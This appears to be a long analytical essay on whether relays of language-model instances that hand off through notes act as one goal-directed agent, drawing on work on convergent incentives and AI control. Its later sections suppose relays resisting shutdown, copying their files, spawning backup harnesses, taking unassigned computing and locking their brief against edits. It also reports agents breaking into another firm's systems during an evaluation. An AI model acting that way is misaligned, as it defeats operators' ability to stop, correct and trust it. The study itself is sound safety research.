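A plain relay, like those that built the compiler, has no overseer of the kind Ngo describes. Each instance does a little overseeing when it reads the notes and decides what to do next, but no instance's episode covers the whole plan. A developer could add a coordinator to watch the project from start to finish, but on a two-week project the coordinator would fill its own context window and need handoffs too. It would then be another relay, and the same questions would apply to it.

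Ngo guessed that Drexler would similarly propose building the overseer out of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. The compiler offers a little evidence for each side, since its relays managed without an overseer until the work became hard to divide.

### Pressure to take people out of the loop

Ngo's other argument is economic. Suppose one AI gives a company strategic advice and another carries it out. If the chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

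The pressure on a relay is easy to calculate. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction $p$ of a process becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Gwern gives the example of a trading system in which a person accounts for half of the delay. However fast the algorithm gets, the system can't run more than twice as fast as before. The same holds for a relay whose instances each work for ten minutes and then wait ten minutes for a reviewer. As the model gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time, and removing it becomes more tempting.

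People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opponent's program could exploit. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of autonomous AI, but expects the pressure to adopt it to continue.

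Gwern was arguing against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build only "tool" AIs, which give information and leave the action to people. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In an unsupervised relay, the next instance takes the driver's place. When instance 4 writes "match the payments next", instance 5 does it without any person considering the advice. Gwern observes that even Google Maps is less passive than it looks, because enough drivers follow its routes to change the traffic.

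He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. A system that can choose what to look at learns more from the same effort, just as a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. An agent can also choose to do only what a tool does, so with enough training it should never be worse.

This is a good reason to let an instance choose which files to read and which tests to run. It is a weak reason to attribute a long horizon to the relay, because an instance can be very active for ten steps and indifferent to what happens at step 100. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed even the claim about intelligence, arguing that most intelligence comes from training on fixed data and that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 had gone into learning to predict text. The proportion has changed since then,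 and Barak never denied that people would build agents.

Commercial pressure will probably lead people to leave relays unattended for longer. But an unattended relay can fail, as Anthropic's plain loop did, so the pressure also favours relays that stay on course by themselves. To build one, a developer could keep improving the notes and the harness, or train the model to work in a relay.

### Training the parts or training the whole

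In an online discussion of Drexler's report, a reader asked why someone couldn't create a dangerous agent just by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a conception of the danger that he took to be close to Drexler's. In this conception, the dangerous system is one that developers have optimised as a whole for one long-term goal, for instance by training all its parts together. The planner and the executor don't form such a system, because their goal depends on what someone asks the planner to do. People can also read the plan first and check that the goal is right. Shah agreed that this didn't clearly solve any major problem, but he considered it a marked difference.

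His criterion makes the training history of a relay important, and some notation helps to show why. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, which all ten instances share. Instance $i$ reads the state $s_{i-1}$ that the last one left and does some work $a_i$, with probability $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_{i-1})$. If developers score each instance on its own part, with $r_i$ as the score, a standard form of reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

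$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_{i-1})\Big]$$

where the term after $r_i$ is the change that would make instance $i$'s work more likely next time. If they score only the finished project, with $R$ as the result at step 100, the direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_{i-1})\Big]$$

Training with separate scores makes the quick conversion of the invoice dates more likely. Training on the finished project makes it less likely, at least on average over many projects, because the lost detail lowers $R$. Such training would also reinforce accurate notes and other work that benefits the project only after an instance has ended. The second formula is the same whether or not $a_4$ and $a_9$ come from different instances. Mathematically, the instances are one policy that acts ten times and keeps its memory in files, which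 is about as close to a single agent as a proponent of the composite view could hope for.

A model trained only in separate sessions has had no such pressure. By Shah's criterion, a relay built from it is closer to the planner and executor than to the dangerous system. The relay may still have been optimised as a whole to some extent. Anthropic's engineers and Carlini each adjusted a relay according to how the project turned out, the engineers by adding the feature list and Carlini by starting to enforce tests. But they made these changes by hand, a few times, and in text that they could read and undo.

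Training can also fall between the two formulas. Greenblatt imagined an AI working toward a six-month goal while a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how well it seems to serve that goal. Such an AI would be more likely to want a good rating than the six-month outcome, and he thought this would make danger less likely. Instance 4 would then preserve the full dates if the reviewer could foresee step 85, but otherwise might not. He also pointed out that training on long-run results is very expensive, even when those results take only two hours. For now, this is a practical reason to expect developers to train more on parts of projects than on whole ones.

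Ngo expects competition to push the other way. He notes that systems whose parts learn together already do better than systems with human-designed connections, because people don't understand which internal structures work best. If that is also true of handoffs, developers will be tempted to let models develop their own form of notes by training on the finished project. The relay would then meet Shah's criterion, and people might no longer be able to read the notes its instances pass to each other.

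Shah's criterion probably shouldn't be treated as a requirement for every kind of agency. A crew who first meet on Monday can sail a ship together on Tuesday, because each already knows how to take up a shared aim. A model that has learned in single sessions to carry out instructions thoroughly might take up the relay's brief in the same way. But if the model wasn't trained on the whole relay, there is less reason to expect its instances to keep to that aim when dropping it would make their own part of the work easier.

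### A person as a series of stages

A different argument for the composite view starts from people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence over time consists only in relations between physical and mental states. The direct psychological links include remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, and keeping a belief or desire. Two stages of a life are *strongly connected* if they share at least half as many direct links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. They are *continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. A woman of seventy may be continuous with herself on a certain day when she was ten, even if she remembers nothing of that day.

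Parfit thought the psychological relations between a person's earlier and later stages, such as memory and intention, mattered whatever caused them. If he was right, a memory could pass through a text file. Instance 5 knows what instance 4 tried, shares its beliefs about the old computer system and carries out its plans. Files are better than brains in one respect, because instance 10 can read the plan exactly as instance 1 wrote it. On this view, people also consist of short-lived stages, so having such stages doesn't prevent a relay from being a long-lived agent.

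The problem with this view is that only the notes set a relay apart as a distinct agent, and they preserve little of what each instance knew. An instance may take hundreds of actions and leave only a paragraph in the progress log, which is well short of half of what a person retains from one day to the next. The shared weights add a great deal of knowledge and character, but they link instance 5 just as closely to an instance that is helping a stranger plan a holiday.

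Notes also connect people who are plainly separate. A nurse coming on shift reads the patient's chart and continues the last nurse's treatment, but they are still two people. The engineers working in shifts in Anthropic's comparison are also separate people. A harness can also start two instances from the same files, both equally continuous with the previous one. Parfit used cases of this kind to argue that identity isn't what matters. For relays, these cases suggest that a developer may learn less from counting agents than from finding out what each branch will do.

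### Whether notes work as memory

Software engineers have a more practical way to count agents. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argues that many so-called multi-agent systems are single agents split into modules. He counts a system as multi-agent only if at least some of its parts have a private state that the other parts can't see, that persists from one call to the next, and that affects what the part does. Using different prompts, tools or models isn't enough, and neither is running parts in parallel.

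His example is a program that writes code and a verifier that checks it. If the verifier starts afresh each time, it is just a function that the coding program calls. If it keeps its earlier comments and uses them, the system is truly multi-agent.

By this test, the firm's ten instances are not ten agents, because the harness calls each of them only once and whatever outlasts them is in files that the next instance can read. Even the compiler's sixteen parallel relays count as one system, because everything they kept was in a shared store. They are a less clear case, though, because they worked without waiting for one another, which Goldberg treats as a feature of more advanced multi-agent systems.

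Under this test, the critic that the firm might place between steps 40 and 41 is another part of the same system if it starts afresh at each review. To make it a second agent, the developer would have to let it keep its own records, hidden from the other instances, and consult them at the next review.

Goldberg's criterion supports the view that the relay is a single system with its files as memory, but not the view that this system pursues a distant goal. He was asking what different software designs can do, and an ordinary accounting program that stores its data in shared files would also count as one system.

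### Whether notes work as intentions

Memory is only part of what unifies a person's actions. Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people have a practical reason to regard themselves as unified. A person has only one body to act with, so she must settle conflicts between her desires. Much of what she does also makes sense only as part of a longer project, such as a career, and in choosing such a project she identifies with the later self who will carry it on.

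A relay has something like a single body, because its files can end up in only one state. When the compiler's instances overwrote one another's fixes to Linux, they were like a person who hasn't settled a conflict about what to do. Instance 1's survey of the records makes sense only as part of the whole move, but a surveyor's day of work on a bridge that others will build also makes sense only as part of the larger project. Korsgaard's account requires the instance to treat the later work as its own, and notes can't establish that merely by describing the later work.

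Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) comes closer to offering a test. For Bratman, intending something involves more than wanting it. An intention rules out conflicting options, raises the problem of how to carry it out, and stays in place unless there is a good reason to reconsider. This persistence lets people coordinate today's actions with next month's.

Suppose instance 1 wrote "Keep full dates in every conversion". The note functions as an intention if instance 4 goes straight to working out how to preserve the dates, without seriously considering the quick conversion. If instance 4 weighs the question again from the beginning, the note has only given it information, as a letter from a colleague might. Anthropic's feature list is somewhere in between. It sets each instance's next problem, and the prompts strongly discourage changes to it, but each instance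 decides afresh which feature matters most. Much of the list's stability also comes from following the developer's orders, which is different from keeping to one's own decision.

Even if the notes worked perfectly as intentions, that wouldn't prove the relay is one agent, because Bratman also used plans to explain how several people act together. Two people painting a house can fit their plans to each other without becoming one agent. Still, if a developer tells every instance to follow the plan and not reopen it, the notes gain more of an intention's stability, and the relay will behave more like a single planner, even when the plan is bad.

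## Views on which neither the relay nor the instance is a full agent

It isn't obvious that the instances in a relay are agents, whereas two people who plan to paint a house together already are. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems built on language models struggle to meet the preconditions for agency, and that adding memory doesn't fix this. If they are right, asking whether a goal belongs to instance 4 or to all ten instances has little point, because both may be too unstable to have one.

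### Four conditions for being the same agent

The conditions concern identity. Perrier and Bennett consider them necessary for agency but not sufficient.

- *Identifiability*: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings. The firm's half-converted records are the material the relay works on, but they also show instance 5 where to start, so it is hard to say which side of the line they fall on.
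- *Continuity*: the agent stays the same during a single run, though it can still adapt. Instance 4 could lose this before any handoff if the harness replaces most of its context with a summary at step 36.
- *Persistence*: the agent stays the same across separate runs. A handoff tests this directly.
- *Consistency*: descriptions of the agent don't contradict each other, and its actions fit its aims. The relay fails if instance 4 writes "full dates kept" and its code drops them.

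People meet the conditions through having a body and a unified mind, and companies through stable legal practices. Language models, by contrast, have four properties that Perrier and Bennett call pathologies. A model is *stateless*, so instance 5 has only the information about step 40 that is in the files. It is *stochastic*, meaning that it picks its words partly at random, so two copies of instance 5 that start from the same files may choose different tasks. It is *semantically sensitive*, so if instance 4 writes "keep full dates where possible" instead of "keep full dates", instance 5 may treat hundreds of records differently. An instruction can also lose influence as more text surrounds it. And a model is *linguistically intermediated*, meaning that everything reaches it as text, so instance 5 works from descriptions of the two computer systems that can omit important details.

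### A stateless model in a system that has a state

Statelessness sounds like the most serious of these problems for a relay, but it is a property of the model. In the notation used earlier for training, instance $i$ reads the files $s_{i-1}$ and does some work $a_i$, which changes the files:

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{i-1}), \qquad s_i = g(s_{i-1}, a_i)$$

Here $g$ stands for whatever the tools and harness do with the work. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but $s_i$ changes from one handoff to the next and can carry forward anything that earlier instances recorded. A system can have memory even if one of its components doesn't, just as a computer has memory even though the circuit that adds numbers doesn't remember its last sum.

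Perrier and Bennett anticipate this reply. They say that memory only adds context to a model that never changes, and that the model's next output can still contradict that memory. They add that two systems can share a model and have partly overlapping memories, which makes them hard to count. These are good reasons to expect trouble at handoffs, but they don't show that a relay can't persist, and Perrier and Bennett call the size of the problem largely an empirical question. Carlini's relays kept working on the same compiler for nearly 2,000 sessions, although the tests probably did much to keep them on task.

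The comparison with companies also supports counting the relay as one agent. If stable legal practices can give a company its identity, a harness that protects the brief from edits and keeps every version of the files might do something similar for the relay. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which presents a benchmark for deployed agents, assumes that an agent can outlive a session, a model version or the machine that hosts it. It cites a design in which identity and memory persist while the model can be replaced. By that standard, the firm could switch to a newer model after instance 5 and still have the same agent.

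A later paper by Perrier and Bennett (2026), *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, defines identity for the whole system, not the model alone. The system's state includes its context, stored memory, policy settings and any documents it has retrieved, and each action turns one state into the next. Perrier and Bennett thus more or less grant that a relay can have a state. The remaining objection, that information can be in storage without being in the model's context when it makes a choice, is narrower and harder to answer.

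Suppose instance 4 reads the rule about full dates at step 31, and a summary at step 36 leaves it out. At step 37 the instance reads that the invoices are urgent, and at step 38 it chooses the quick conversion. Someone who checks the whole run will find both the rule and the deadline, but at no step did the model have both. If $g_1(t)$ means that the rule is in the context at step $t$, and $g_2(t)$ means the same for the deadline, then

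$$\exists t\,\big(g_1(t)\wedge g_2(t)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists t\,g_1(t)\,\wedge\,\exists t\,g_2(t)$$

but the reverse doesn't follow. Perrier and Bennett turn the difference into two scores. One is the share of periods in which every part of an agent's identity appears at some point, and the other is the share in which all the parts appear together, which can never be higher. An agent can therefore answer separate questions about its role and its rules correctly, and still act without regard to one of them.

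During an uninterrupted session, text normally stays in the context once the model has read it, so the gap should appear mainly at summaries and handoffs. A harness can narrow it by giving every new instance the brief and all standing rules, though the model may still not follow them. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) also proposes scores for the original four conditions, including one that compares the goals that restarted instances report.

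### An agent in separate pieces

The four conditions apply to a single thing that has all of an agent's properties. On another view, *decomposed agency*, those properties can belong to different systems, none of which has to be an agent. Familiar cases come close to this, such as a doctor who treats a patient in a coma, supplying the knowledge and the action but trying to serve the patient's wishes. The view separates four features, each of which can be found in the firm's relay.

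| Feature | Meaning | Where it sits in the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The outcomes to bring about | The brief and the task list, and behind them the firm's managers |
| Implementation capacity | The ability to act on the world | The tools and passwords that the harness supplies |
| Situational awareness | Knowledge of the relevant circumstances | Instance 1's survey, later notes, and whatever the current instance looks up |
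| Planning capacity | The ability to choose actions that serve the goal | The model, while an instance is running |

The files contain a goal but can't act on it, the model can plan for almost any goal it is given, and the harness connects the pieces. A developer can use this breakdown without first deciding what the agent is. Replacing the brief and the task list should change what the relay works toward, and withdrawing the passwords limits what it can do even if its goal stays the same.

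The map is less reliable if the pieces don't separate cleanly. A model might have something like a hired consultant's ulterior motives. If training has left it inclined to get items marked as passing whether or not the work is sound, every instance brings a second goal that isn't written in any file, and replacing the brief would not remove that goal.

Decomposed agency also allows the assembled system to be an agent, even a very effective one. It differs from the one-agent view mainly on whether the parts belong together permanently, since the same model can plan for the firm and, later the same day, for its competitor.

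### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a simpler division, between a model that predicts text and the runtime, the software that turns the text into action. The name alludes to Descartes' separation of mind and body, but here it describes only software. The paper argues that prediction in brains evolved to help control the body and remains tightly connected to memory and movement. Language models learned to predict text first, and engineers added the means of control afterwards.

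In the firm's relay, instance 4 writes a command to run the conversion script. The harness checks permissions, runs the script and returns the result as text. It also controls when the instance stops and what happens after a crash. None of this reaches the model unless the harness reports it as text. The same restriction applies at a handoff. The choice between the two conversions may have been very close for instance 4, but instance 5 has no record of that unless instance 4 wrote it down.

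This division helps explain why the same model can look like a persistent agent in one relay and not in another. Opus 4.5 left a website half-built in Anthropic's plain loop but did much better with a feature list and a fixed routine, so its persistence depended on the harness as well as the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this sensitivity as a safety problem, because a small change to the software around a model can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

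The boundary can also weaken. When developers train models on the results of long sequences of actions, the models can learn when to stop, what to record and how to recover from errors. The paper predicts that control will keep moving into the model unless people resist it. This shift would improve performance and leave outside overseers with less to adjust. Anthropic took a small step in that direction when it dropped context resets, because a newer model no longer needed the harness to keep it from finishing early. The paper doesn't measure how far the shift has gone. But the more of these functions an instance takes over, the harder it is to argue that it is only a component.

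### The person who wrote the brief

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, describes so-called agentic AI as *delegated human agency*. People set the objective, the limits, the measure of success and the stopping conditions, and the software chooses and carries out operations within them. The firm's managers decided that the records should move and wrote the brief, so on this view the goal remains theirs throughout.

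For Fenoglio, an agent must do more than steer towards an outcome. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he holds that an agent has a place in a social practice where others can ask for its reasons and hold it to its commitments. In his view, neither one instance nor a relay of ten has such a place. He accepts that no behaviour could prove him wrong, because his claim concerns a system's standing among people, not its abilities. His argument therefore has little bearing on goal-directedness as defined here, which depends only on behaviour.

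Cases are harder for Fenoglio when the work departs from what the person who wrote the brief wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fenoglio, who cites OpenAI's statement, calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". On his account, the models pursued the narrow objective people had given them, but by a route nobody had foreseen. They crossed the boundary set for them before the people monitoring them stepped in.

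Even on that account, the evaluators presumably didn't want their agents to break into another company's systems, so the agents followed the wording of the objective but not its purpose. Fenoglio replies that responsibility stays with people, because they chose the objective, the permissions and the boundary. He seems right, but anyone who wants to predict what the agents will try next needs to know how far the agents will go to reach the objective, which the brief alone would not have shown.

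A relay can also depart from its brief less noticeably. Suppose instance 3 adds a note that archived invoices don't matter, and every later instance skips them, though nobody at the firm asked for this. Fenoglio would hold the firm responsible for failing to check, and he would deny that notes no person reads count as communication. But he accepts that exchanges between machines can have effects without a human reader, and here the effect is that the archived invoices are missing at step 100.

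He also accepts that systems can exploit flaws in their objectives, and compares this to metal fatigue, which is a real danger even though aircraft have no goals. The comparison is fair, but an engineer still has to predict where the metal will crack. Describing a relay as if it had a goal may be the best available way to predict where it will fail.

### A process that continues whoever does the work

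Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, offers a way to predict such behaviour without treating the system as an agent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people can lead at different times. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (posting as tkgilbert), who contributed to the concept, explains that "agent-agnostic" applies when roles explain more than the particular agents who fill them.

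A relay fits this description well. If instance 6 crashes, the harness starts another instance, which reads the same task list and takes over the same role. Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course. In his main examples, the loop is competition between companies. Two of his stories differ in whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, but both end with automated companies using up resources that people need to survive. The relay's loop is much simpler, consisting of a list of unfinished tasks and a program that starts a new instance while any tasks remain.

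Even this simple loop can be dangerous. Suppose a mistake in the task list causes instance 6 to delete records that the firm still needs. An operator notices and stops the instance. The harness detects that instance 6 has ended and starts instance 7, which reads the list and resumes the deletions. The relay continues despite the operator's attempt to stop it, even though no instance tried to avoid being stopped. The operator should have stopped the harness or corrected the list. Critch similarly says of the walkers that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it.

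He prefers not to call these processes agents, because he thinks the term would confuse more than it would help. For readers who do want to use it, he suggests an informal definition in which the process has a boundary that cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A relay comes close to meeting both conditions.

The restaurant example also has a limit, because the group's robustness depends on goals its members already have. The walkers reach the restaurant because each of them wants to go there. If the instances didn't take up the task, a harness could restart them forever without moving any records. A relay is also less robust than an economy, since its owner can switch off the loop, and one of Carlini's instances ended its own loop by accident.

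Critch's approach is compatible with much of the other views. Drexler may be right that every instance is a bounded service, but such services can still keep a harmful process going. A process that doesn't need the same agent throughout can stay harmful even if Perrier and Bennett are right that nothing remains the same agent across a handoff. Decomposed agency and the division between model and runtime help locate the control loop, which lies partly in the files and partly in the harness. Fenoglio can still hold the people who built the loop responsible for it.

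The largest concession is to Soares, who expects a capable system to keep reaching its target despite obstacles. He uses "wanting" to mean roughly that pattern, so much of the remaining disagreement is about the word. One substantive difference is foresight. A loop that restarts instances responds to a shutdown only after it has happened, whereas a system that planned for step 100 might foresee a shutdown at step 60 and act at step 55 to prevent it. A process can be robust in Critch's sense without this foresight.

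## Whether convergent incentives arise for the relay

A relay that foresaw a shutdown at step 60 would have a reason to prevent it only if outcomes after step 60 affected its choices. The same goes for gathering resources and protecting the brief. A small calculation helps show which length of time produces these incentives.

### A purchase at step 1

Suppose instance 1 of the firm's relay can use 20 units of computing time at step 1 to set up extra capacity, which then saves 1 unit in each of the project's 100 steps, including the first. Instance 1 runs for ten steps. If it counts only those steps, the extra capacity saves 10 units, a net loss of 10. If it counts the whole project, the capacity saves 100 units, a net gain of 80, although instance 1 will have ended before 90 of those units are saved. Setting up the capacity produces a net gain whenever instance 1 counts more than 20 steps.

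A planner may also give later returns less weight. The usual method is to multiply a return by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. One unit per step over $n$ steps is then worth

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{t-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 100$, the returns are worth about 19.9 units, slightly less than the price. With $\gamma = 0.96$ they are worth about 24.6, and the purchase is worthwhile. No one can look up a language model's discount factor, so the exact threshold has little practical use. But $n$ is the number of steps that count, not the instance's lifespan. It equals ten only if instance 1 is indifferent to everything after its own end.

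If all ten instances were indifferent in this way, each would refuse the purchase, and the project would use 80 more units than it needed. A developer who noticed the waste could use the brief to tell instance 1 to buy the capacity. The relay would then invest for step 100 even though no instance cared about that step.

The incentive also shrinks as the project goes on. When instance 9 starts at step 81, only 20 steps remain, and the same purchase just breaks even. Instance 10 would lose 10 units by making it, no matter how much it cared about the result.

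### What a relay would have a reason to protect

Even if the relay's choices do aim at step 100, some items on the standard list of convergent goals look quite different for it, since the list was written with a single continuous agent in mind.

Self-preservation changes the most in a relay. A relay continues as long as the harness keeps calling the model and the carried state survives. If someone stops the harness for good at step 60, the firm never gets its records moved. If someone deletes the files but leaves the harness running, instance 7 has to begin the survey again, and the project loses sixty steps of work. So a relay aimed at step 100 has a reason to protect both the harness and the files. It might copy its files to a second machine, as any careful engineer would. It might also schedule a second copy of the harness to start if the first one stops, which would alarm an operator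 who had just ordered a stop.

Resource acquisition mostly concerns the computing budget. Every call to the model costs money, and if the budget runs out at step 80, the project ends there. An instance could respond by working more economically or by asking the firm for a larger budget. It could also use machines that nobody had assigned to the project.

For a relay, better technology means better scripts and tests, and better reasoning means a better model for later instances. A relay may be easier to manage than a single continuous agent when the model is replaced. An agent whose goals are in its weights might resist replacement by a successor with different goals. In a relay, the new model reads the same brief, so the project gains from the change if the new model follows instructions at least as well as the old one. This doesn't hold if the current model has leanings that aren't in any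 file, because replacing the model would remove them.

For the relay, preserving goals means protecting the wording of the brief and the task list. If someone changes "move every record" to "move current records" at step 60, instances 7 to 10 will probably do the smaller job. An instance with the goal of moving every record would have a reason to lock the file beforehand or repeat the original wording in its notes.

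Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument seems less persuasive for a relay. Instance 6 still has the old goal when it decides whether to lock the file, and the edit would give instance 7 the new one. For instance 6, allowing the edit is much like handing a job to someone who will do a different one.

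Preserving a particular instance is not a convergent incentive for the relay. If instance 4 is stopped at step 36, the project loses only what isn't yet in the files. If the instance last saved its work at step 34, the project loses two steps, plus the time its replacement takes to read the notes. The relay therefore has a reason to save often, and the project loses very little when an instance ends after saving its work. Bostrom's remark that a program with copies has less reason to preserve any one of them applies here almost without change.

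There are two exceptions. If the firm intends to start instance 5 with a different brief, instance 4 is the last one that will pursue the old goal, so its survival matters to that goal. An instance that aims only to get its own part accepted has a reason to keep running until step 40, but not after that.

Developers build many of these protections deliberately. They back up the files, restart crashed sessions and stop instances from editing the brief. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and finds them throughout the economy, because software that destroys itself or loses its settings doesn't stay in use for long. He warns against inferring from them that a system has a will. He also notes that security software can protect a program from tampering and still let its owner upgrade or replace it. The firm should want roughly the same for its brief,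 since stopping instances from editing it is harmless as long as the firm still can.

### Bounded and open-ended briefs

Drexler's reply applies even if the relay is a single agent with a single goal. He argues that the convergent goals follow only from final goals of indefinite scope and duration. He cites Bostrom's own *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, intelligence does not enlarge a bounded goal such as translating one sentence. Gathering resources for the long term would waste effort on such a task, and training can penalise both the waste and the planning behind it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that completing an assignment on time and within budget isn't an open-ended objective, so optimising it means using fewer resources.

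The firm's move is a bounded task, so the purchase at step 1 can be used to check this. Suppose the work needs 3 units of computing per step, or 300 in all. With the extra capacity it needs 2 per step, and the total falls to 220, including the purchase price of 20. A relay that minimized its resource use would therefore buy the capacity. Drexler's principle allows acquiring resources but limits how much is worth acquiring. No purchase can save more than the 300 units the job would otherwise use. If a second purchase at the same price saved a tenth of a unit per step, it would save only 10 units in total, so the relay would decline it.

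The limit holds only if the brief penalizes resource use and defines when the task is finished. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that a narrow goal can justify an enormous subgoal. An AI told to play the best possible game of chess could always use more hardware. "Move the records with the smallest possible chance of error" has the same fault, because another round of checking can always lower the chance. "Move the records, check each one twice, and stop" avoids this fault because it specifies when the work is finished.

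Even a well-bounded brief leaves instances with a reason to avoid interruption before the job is done. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* answers that correcting a system isn't a problem when its plans include ways to revise them. The firm could write into the brief that stopping on request counts as success. But a bounded goal doesn't guarantee that instances would give that line as much weight as the dozens of unfinished tasks in front of them, so this would have to be tested.

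If the firm instead tells the relay to keep its systems running and improving, with no final step, the value of one unit per step becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Worth over 100 steps | Worth with no final step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.96 | 24.6 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1 (no discount) | 100 | No limit |

Removing the final step barely affects a system that discounts steeply, because it already ignored most of what came after step 50. It makes a large difference to a patient system. With no discounting, capacity that lasts forever is worth buying at any price. The incentive also stops fading. Instance 9 was indifferent to the purchase in the bounded project, but in the endless one instance 900 has as much reason to buy as instance 1.

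Drexler doesn't dispute this. His 2019 report describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* likewise accepts that the usual analysis is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. His disagreement with his critics is therefore largely about which briefs people will write. He says practical tasks are naturally bounded. That is true of moving records, but less obviously true of running a company's advertising or defending its network, jobs for which a relay that never finishes would be attractive.

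### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculations so far concern one invented project. Turner, Smith, Shah, Critch and colleagues (2019) seek a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, about which actions would be best for most goals.

The model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before. A *policy* says which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

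$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R$ is the most that an agent starting from $s$ could earn under $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many possible reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and rescales the rest so that it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has power $\tfrac12$, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has power $\tfrac23$, the average of the better of two draws.

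A reward function's values can be reassigned to the states in every possible order. Turner and colleagues count an action as favoured by "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, it wins in at least as many of these reassignments as it loses. Suppose a relay could end up shut down or in any of nine other states where it could remain, and all ten rewards differ. Shutdown has the highest reward in one tenth of the reassignments. In the other nine tenths, a policy that maximises average reward over an unlimited future avoids it. They prove a general version of this for $\gamma = 1$ and conclude that such policies tend to avoid shutdown whenever it is a dead end and other places to stay are available.

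At $\gamma = 0$ the tendency can disappear. In their main example, when only the next reward counts, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal, even though going right leaves more options open later. The incentive to make the purchase at step 1 also depended on how much of the future counted. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, they prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal, but only where one set of options contains a copy of the other, a condition few realistic environments meet. They conjecture, but do not prove, that policies with $\gamma$ close to 1 would gather resources at other agents' expense.

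Applying this to a relay requires deciding what counts as a state. If the states are the successive versions of the files, the dead end is the state in which the harness makes no more calls. The end of instance 4 isn't a dead end, because the harness starts instance 5 and everything reachable before is still reachable. If the model covers only instance 4, its end is a dead end, but every policy reaches it at step 40. An instance has no reason to resist the handoff in either model, and it has a reason to keep the harness running only in the first.

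The theorems also give equal weight to every reassignment of rewards, but the firm did not choose its brief at random. "Move the records and stop" gives the highest reward to a stopped state, so it is one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards. They also note that their results cover optimal policies in finite models, whereas learned policies are rarely optimal and agents in real tasks usually can't observe the full state.

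Even within the theory, the action that leads to more power can be the worse choice, because extra options don't help with a goal that another route serves more directly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a state with power $\tfrac34$ and another to a state with power $\tfrac23$, yet the second action is the better choice with probability $\tfrac23$.

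### From useful to pursued

Even if power would help with most goals, most agents wouldn't necessarily seek it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with most of his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk.

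Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds that such an agent is more likely than chance to leave less to luck, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He disagrees with Southan, Ward and Semler about the tendency to keep present desires, so it is still unclear whether to expect a relay to protect its brief.

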